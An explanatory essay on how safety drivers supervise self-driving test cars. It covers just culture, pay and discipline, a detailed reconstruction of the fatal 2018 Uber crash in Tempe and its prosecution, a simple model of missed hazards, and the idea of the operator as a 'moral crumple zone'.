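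Some researchers would prefer to let the person drive and use the camera to decide when automation should step in as a backup. A team that included de Winter tested such a system in a simulator study with 91 participants, using an eye tracker to detect distraction. The team assumed that people are probably not suited to supervising automation at all. A company testing driverless software can't adopt this solution, because the software has to drive.

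### Concealment and just culture

At Carrier B, where drivers blocked their cameras, managers had been with the company for an average of two years, and the main safety manager for less than one. At Carrier A, where managers averaged almost 19 years, drivers were less suspicious, and the recorders saved only ten events with a blocked camera. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration report attributes the difference to trust, and warns that drivers may see video monitoring as an invasion of privacy or a "blame the driver" programme. Two companies are too few to prove that trust was the cause. Drivers can also defeat monitoring without blocking a camera. Bell and colleagues mention an ambulance study whose researchers acknowledged that crews might have fooled a seat-belt sensor by fastening the belt behind their backs.

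Punishment can also make an employer's records improve more than the driving does. Suppose safety drivers make 100 harmless misses a year and report half of them. The company starts to punish misses, and drivers make only 90 but report just one in ten, so reports fall from 50 to nine. Managers would see an improvement of 82 percent when the real one was 10 percent, and they would have 41 fewer reports to help them find out why drivers were missing things. If most of the misses came from a badly designed display or overly long shifts, the company might have prevented far more than ten by acting on the reports.

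A safety driver who expects punishment for a miss can also protect himself by taking over at the slightest doubt. This could be useful at a crowded junction, but doing it everywhere may expose other road users to unnecessary braking.

Aviation has tried to deal with these problems through a "just culture". The European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines this as a culture that doesn't punish front-line staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. In the United States, pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a NASA database within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if no accident or crime was involved.

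Punishment can reduce phone use because drivers choose to use their phones. It does little to prevent honest lapses, which they don't choose, and it discourages them from reporting those lapses. A company that punishes both alike therefore receives fewer reports of lapses without preventing many of them.

The main objection to a just culture is that it weakens responsibility. A driver who knows his employer will excuse lapses has less reason to sleep well or ask for a break. He also has a reason to describe his choices as lapses, since nobody can check whether his mind wandered. Someone injured by the car may reasonably feel that it makes little difference whether the driver was texting or daydreaming.

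A company can meet part of this objection by holding drivers responsible for precautions instead of lapses. It can require them to put their phones away, take their breaks and report fatigue, and discipline those who don't, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because it can check phones and breaks on every shift, it would catch violations far more reliably than if it penalized drivers only after a crash. A camera would also help distinguish phone use from daydreaming, which would protect honest drivers and expose dishonest ones. Fatigue is harder to check, because a driver who expects to lose a day's pay for reporting it will say he feels fine.

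Error will still be hard to distinguish from recklessness in some cases, such as when a driver knew he was tired but his supervisor had pressed him to finish the shift. Drivers have little reason to trust the decision if the manager who set the shifts makes it. And even if an employer promises not to discipline a driver who reports a lapse, a prosecutor could still charge him.

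## Pay, discipline and blame for safety drivers

Arizona prosecutors charged a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe in March 2018. Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge five years later. The case also left an unusually detailed record of what Uber rewarded and punished in its safety drivers and how closely it checked on them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined Uber's policies as well as the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

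### What safety drivers gain and lose

An hourly wage pays a safety driver as much for looking at his phone as for looking at the road. It gives him a financial reason to watch only if he might lose it. Suppose he earns $5 an hour more than he could elsewhere and expects to work another 2,000 hours, so that dismissal would cost him $10,000. If using his phone carries a 1 percent chance of dismissal per shift, it costs him $100 a shift on average. If the chance is one in 10,000, it costs him $1, and doubling his pay advantage raises that only to $2. (These figures are invented.)

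Higher pay could still help by attracting more careful applicants or persuading experienced drivers to stay. Pay isn't the job's only attraction, though. In *Former Uber Backup Driver* (2018), a man named Kelley says he left technical support to work on "cutting-edge technology".

Uber rewarded its safety drivers for overall performance. It judged Vasquez on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and gave her a reward for the last quarter of 2017. None of these criteria directly measures whether a driver watches the road, though a manager might count that as professionalism. Uber also made phone use at the wheel one of the most serious offences, with dismissal as the penalty. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked video found that 18 drivers had broken the phone policy. They dismissed only nine and retrained the rest.

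Taking over also created work. After a takeover, a tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the software. The driver was supposed to press one if he could, and later report the takeover to his supervisor. If he let the car carry on and nothing happened, he had nothing to report. The extra work was small, and Uber encouraged drivers to intervene by telling them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. But the work fell only on drivers who took over, much as the penalty for false alarms in some payoff schemes falls only on people who respond.

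Safety drivers can get hurt as well. In late August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch reported on injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. According to Haberler's *Otonom Araç Test Sürücülerinde Artan Yaralanmalar* (2026), a Turkish summary, the records show more than two dozen injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) attributes the injuries to hard braking. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions sprains and whiplash and says the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there. Contractors at Zoox told TechCrunch that the software sometimes shut down and stopped the car suddenly.

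The records are incomplete because OSHA's reporting rules are narrow, and an injury count doesn't show how risky the job is without the hours driven. But the records do show that some drivers are hurt when the software brakes for no reason. Watching the road more closely wouldn't prevent these injuries, since there is nothing on the road to see. A driver who learns where the car tends to brake may take over just before it gets there, which protects him from a neck injury but gives the company less information about the fault.

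Some monitors have less control than a driver does. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, it moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Electrek later found from federal data that Tesla had reported nine crashes there between July and November 2025, all with a monitor in the car. They included a collision with a cyclist and one with an animal at 27 miles an hour. Someone in the passenger seat of an ordinary car has no steering wheel or pedals, so he may notice a hazard in time and still be unable to steer around it. The crashes therefore don't show that the monitors were inattentive.

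### The crash in Tempe

Vasquez had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed the 11.2-mile test route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was on her second loop. A camera inside the car filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before she set off. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards that spot. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for the car to travel a third of a mile at the 45 mph speed limit. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

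According to the streaming company's records, Vasquez's account was playing a television show for the whole trip. The camera could not see the phone in the console, so the NTSB inferred from these records and the direction of her gaze that she was watching the show. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no activity at that time.

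The table gives the NTSB's reconstruction of the final seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the console |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead, as she walks her bicycle across the road |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, which brings Herzberg into an attentive driver's normal field of view |
| 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
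| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for a second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond, and concluded that such a driver would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Attention might not have been enough, though, since more than a quarter of Victor's test-track drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. The Uber car was also slowing slightly for a planned right turn, and an attentive driver might have thought it was slowing for Herzberg.

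The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded the record of where she had been each time it reclassified her. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its drivers for such crossings, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and drivers told the NTSB that they often met jaywalkers.

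Uber had deliberately limited emergency braking as well. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second in case the hazard was false or the driver took over. If it was then too late to avoid the crash, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. In signal detection terms, Uber had set a strict criterion for emergency braking, which reduced false alarms and relied on the driver to catch the misses. The injuries at Waymo and Zoox show why a company might want fewer false alarms, but the miss in Tempe ended in a pedestrian's death.

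Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own automatic emergency brakes. Uber switched them off while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

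The NTSB ruled out several explanations for Vasquez's inattention. It found no evidence of fatigue, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. She knew how the software worked. Nineteen minutes before the crash, she took control within three seconds of a warning that the software was disengaging. Shorter shifts or more training would therefore probably not have saved Herzberg, and a quick response to a prompt was a poor guide to whether Vasquez was watching the road.

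### One driver and few checks

When Vasquez began training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road while the other made notes on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who made notes on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

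The change removed a second observer and gave the remaining driver an official reason to look away from the road. Uber encouraged drivers to report colleagues who broke the rules, and the NTSB notes that nobody ever reported Vasquez. But from late October 2017, she had no colleague beside her who could see and report a violation.

Managers could have used camera footage in place of a witness, but they seldom looked at it. Uber said it made random spot-checks, then acknowledged that they were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. Uber did warn its drivers about phone use. *I'm the Operator*, a 2022 Wired feature republished by the True Story Award, describes a poster in Uber's garage that showed a driver looking at a phone, with the warning "It Can Wait".

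Regular checks would have taken little staff time. Uber had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Watching one randomly chosen minute of every driver's shift would have taken a reviewer a little over four hours a day, even if all 254 had worked. A driver who spent a tenth of every shift on his phone would have a 10 percent chance of being caught at each check, and an 88 percent chance over 20 shifts. A driver who used it for only two minutes of each eight-hour shift would have an 8 percent chance over the same period. The checks would therefore catch heavy users quickly but miss most occasional ones. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, so almost any minute of that trip would have concerned a reviewer.

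The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber said it used the system for coaching. It limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two, and had them sign a separate phone policy. It kept Volvo's emergency brakes on and removed the one-second delay. In a simulation by Uber, the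 newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

### Who faced charges

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because they had worked with Uber, so the decision on charges went to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019, quoted in Phoenix New Times) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The NTSB did not publish its findings on Uber's oversight until eight months later, although prosecutors may already have known many of the facts. The NTSB's conclusions also don't settle who is legally at fault, since its job is to explain and prevent accidents.

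In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a prison sentence of at least a year, according to the television station KTNV. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Under the plea agreement, a court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

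Only Vasquez received a criminal sentence, but Uber faced other consequences. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018, laying off Vasquez. It also quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article.

### How much each measure could improve detection

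A simple calculation shows how far better pay or closer monitoring could reduce misses. All the rates are invented. Let i be the share of time that a driver chooses to spend on something else, l the share of the remaining time that he loses to lapses, and d the chance that he detects an event when he is attending. If events are equally likely at any time, then:

share of events detected = (1 − i) × (1 − l) × d

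With i at 20 percent, l at 10 percent and d at 90 percent, the driver detects 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 64.8 percent, of events. He would detect 81 percent if he stopped choosing to look away, and 85.5 percent if he also had half as many lapses. Different measures affect different terms in this calculation.

| What the driver loses events to | Starting rate | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen inattention | 20% of the time | Random checks of footage, penalties for phone use, a second person in the car |
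| Lapses | 10% of the remaining time | Breaks, shorter shifts, specific goals, unpredictable visits from a supervisor |
| Events missed while attending | 10% of those events | Training with feedback, clearer displays of what the car plans to do, a lower cost for needless takeovers |

If the company can tell who has earned it, a bonus could reduce chosen inattention and perhaps some lapses. It could also raise the third term, but drivers would then make more needless takeovers.

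The benefit of ending chosen inattention depends heavily on the starting rates.

| Chosen inattention | Lapses | Detection when attending | Now | No chosen inattention | Lapses halved too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 90% | 64.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 34% | 10% | 90% | 53.5% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 90% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 90% | 59.9% | 63.0% | 76.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 60% | 43.2% | 54.0% | 57.0% |

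The second row uses the share of time that Vasquez spent looking down. For a driver like her, ending chosen inattention would cut misses by more than half. For a conscientious driver who daydreams a lot, as in the fourth row, it would raise the share of events caught by only about three percentage points. A company that knows only how many events its drivers miss can't tell which kind of driver it employs. It would need footage to estimate chosen inattention, and something like inserted test events to estimate the rest.

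The calculation also assumes that a driver who puts his phone away will be as attentive in that time as in the rest of the shift. He may daydream more, because he has nothing to relieve his boredom. If his attention lapsed for 30 percent of the time he used to spend on his phone, detection would rise from 64.8 to 77.4 percent instead of 81.

Drivers may also choose to look away when hazards are less likely. If hazards were only half as common per minute when the driver was on his phone, he would already detect 72 percent of them, and giving up the phone would add nine percentage points. But drivers can misjudge when it is safe to look away, and Vasquez's longest look away was on the road where she later hit Herzberg.

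In theory, a second person in the car could achieve more than either change. If two people each detected 64.8 percent of events independently, together they would detect 87.6 percent. Real pairs would do worse because both people would find the same hazards hard to see, and each might rely on the other to watch. The second person would still match the effect of ending chosen inattention if he caught 46 percent of the events the driver missed. He might also embarrass the driver into leaving the phone alone. However, he would roughly double the labour cost of each car, and he would have to warn the driver early enough to act.

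Victor's drivers showed that detecting a hazard is not always enough to prevent a crash, so every figure in the table is an upper limit on the share of crashes the driver would prevent.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 article that people who supervise automated systems can serve as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if he had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, operators made errors that the design of the systems had made more likely.

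The criminal outcome in Tempe fits this argument well. Uber's managers chose to use one driver instead of two, to switch off Volvo's emergency brakes, and to leave most of the footage unwatched. Changing any one of these decisions might have prevented the death, but prosecutors charged only the driver. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that street safety advocates criticised the charge for leaving out her employer and the maker of the car.

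The argument fits less well in other respects. The NTSB publicly criticised Uber's safety culture, Arizona stopped its testing, and Uber had to reorganise its programme. Vasquez also had more control than Elish's term suggests, because she could have left her phone in her bag, even though she had no say in how the software classified Herzberg. The Arizona State Law Journal article questions whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly when the car neither stops nor warns her, but the NTSB estimated that Vasquez would have had two to four seconds to respond if she had been watching the road.

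A defender of the prosecution can add that watching the road was Vasquez's job. Vasquez accepted pay for it, completed three weeks of training, and knew the software was still under development. Other road users had no way to protect themselves from a driver who didn't watch. Neglect is generally criminal only when it is a gross departure from reasonable care, and watching television while supervising an experimental car fits that description much better than a moment's daydreaming does. If such neglect had no legal consequences, some drivers might be more tempted to look at their phones.

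The part about duty seems right to me in outline but says little about how much blame belongs to anyone else.

Vasquez and Uber's managers could both have been at fault for the death, because her failure to watch the road doesn't excuse the managers for not checking on her.

The claim about deterrence is harder to assess. Vasquez took her eyes off the road despite risking dismissal and prosecution, but one crash can't show that liability deters nobody, because drivers who leave their phones alone for fear of prosecution don't appear in accident reports. Prosecution is a remote threat, though, because it requires a serious crash, and Vasquez was sentenced more than five years after hers. A weekly check of the footage would be far more certain, so it would probably deter drivers better.

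If liability deters neglect, it should also deter neglect by companies, which can do more to prevent a crash. A driver who fears prosecution can put his phone away, but only the company can hire a second person or reconnect the emergency brakes. The company can also dismiss drivers who use their phones, so holding it liable gives drivers a reason to watch as well. If only the driver is liable, the company has little reason to change anything. The NTSB similarly recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing driver inattention, and have experts evaluate the plan before allowing any tests.

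An analysis on the website Visual Expert goes further and argues that the NTSB contradicted itself. The NTSB described at length how badly people monitor reliable automation and called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", yet it named her failure to monitor the automation as the probable cause. Blaming her makes little sense if any driver would have failed in her position.

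But a failure can be predictable across a workforce without being unavoidable for each person in it. A company that employs 254 drivers and seldom checks on them should expect some to use their phones, and Uber had direct evidence of the problem in the 18 violations it found. This strengthens the case against the company, but it doesn't show that Vasquez couldn't have kept her eyes on the road. The contradiction would be more serious if she had been looking ahead and had failed to take in what she saw, because trying harder doesn't reliably prevent that.

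### Footage before and after a crash

Uber's camera helped investigators establish what Vasquez was doing, but it did not stop her. Footage can prevent a crash only if someone, or software, responds to it beforehand. The chime that Uber added later could bring a driver's eyes back to the road within seconds, and a random check could lead to a conversation with the driver within days. Footage that managers open only after a crash cannot help the victim, but it may help prevent the next crash. The NTSB used Uber's footage to work out what had gone wrong and recommend changes, while prosecutors had to decide whether someone had committed a crime.

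A camera that nobody monitors might still deter phone use while drivers believe somebody watches the footage, but that belief is unlikely to last. Vasquez worked for Uber for nine months without a reprimand. If she had used her phone on earlier shifts (there is no evidence either way), she would have learned from each uneventful shift that she could get away with it.

Records that come too late to prevent a crash can still help assign blame more accurately. Vasquez told investigators she had been looking at the tablet, which was part of her job. If the tablet's records had confirmed this, much of the responsibility would have shifted to Uber for having one person monitor both the tablet and the road. Video showing her watching the road with her hands hovering over the wheel would have been her best defence. Drivers therefore have good reason to want reliable records, as long as they and their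 lawyers can see them.

Uber's managers also recorded a spot-check only if it revealed a violation. Uber could therefore show that 18 drivers had broken the phone policy, but not how often its managers had checked. After a crash, an investigator with records like these can time a driver's glances to the second, but has to rely on interviews to find out what the managers did.

A company could correct this by logging every check, including those that found nothing, and what the manager did next. It could also record how long each driver was at the wheel, whether he took his breaks, and why managers changed the number of people in the car. This log would help managers notice that nobody had checked a particular driver for months. It would also be evidence against the company if they noticed and did nothing, so companies may not keep one unless a regulator requires it.
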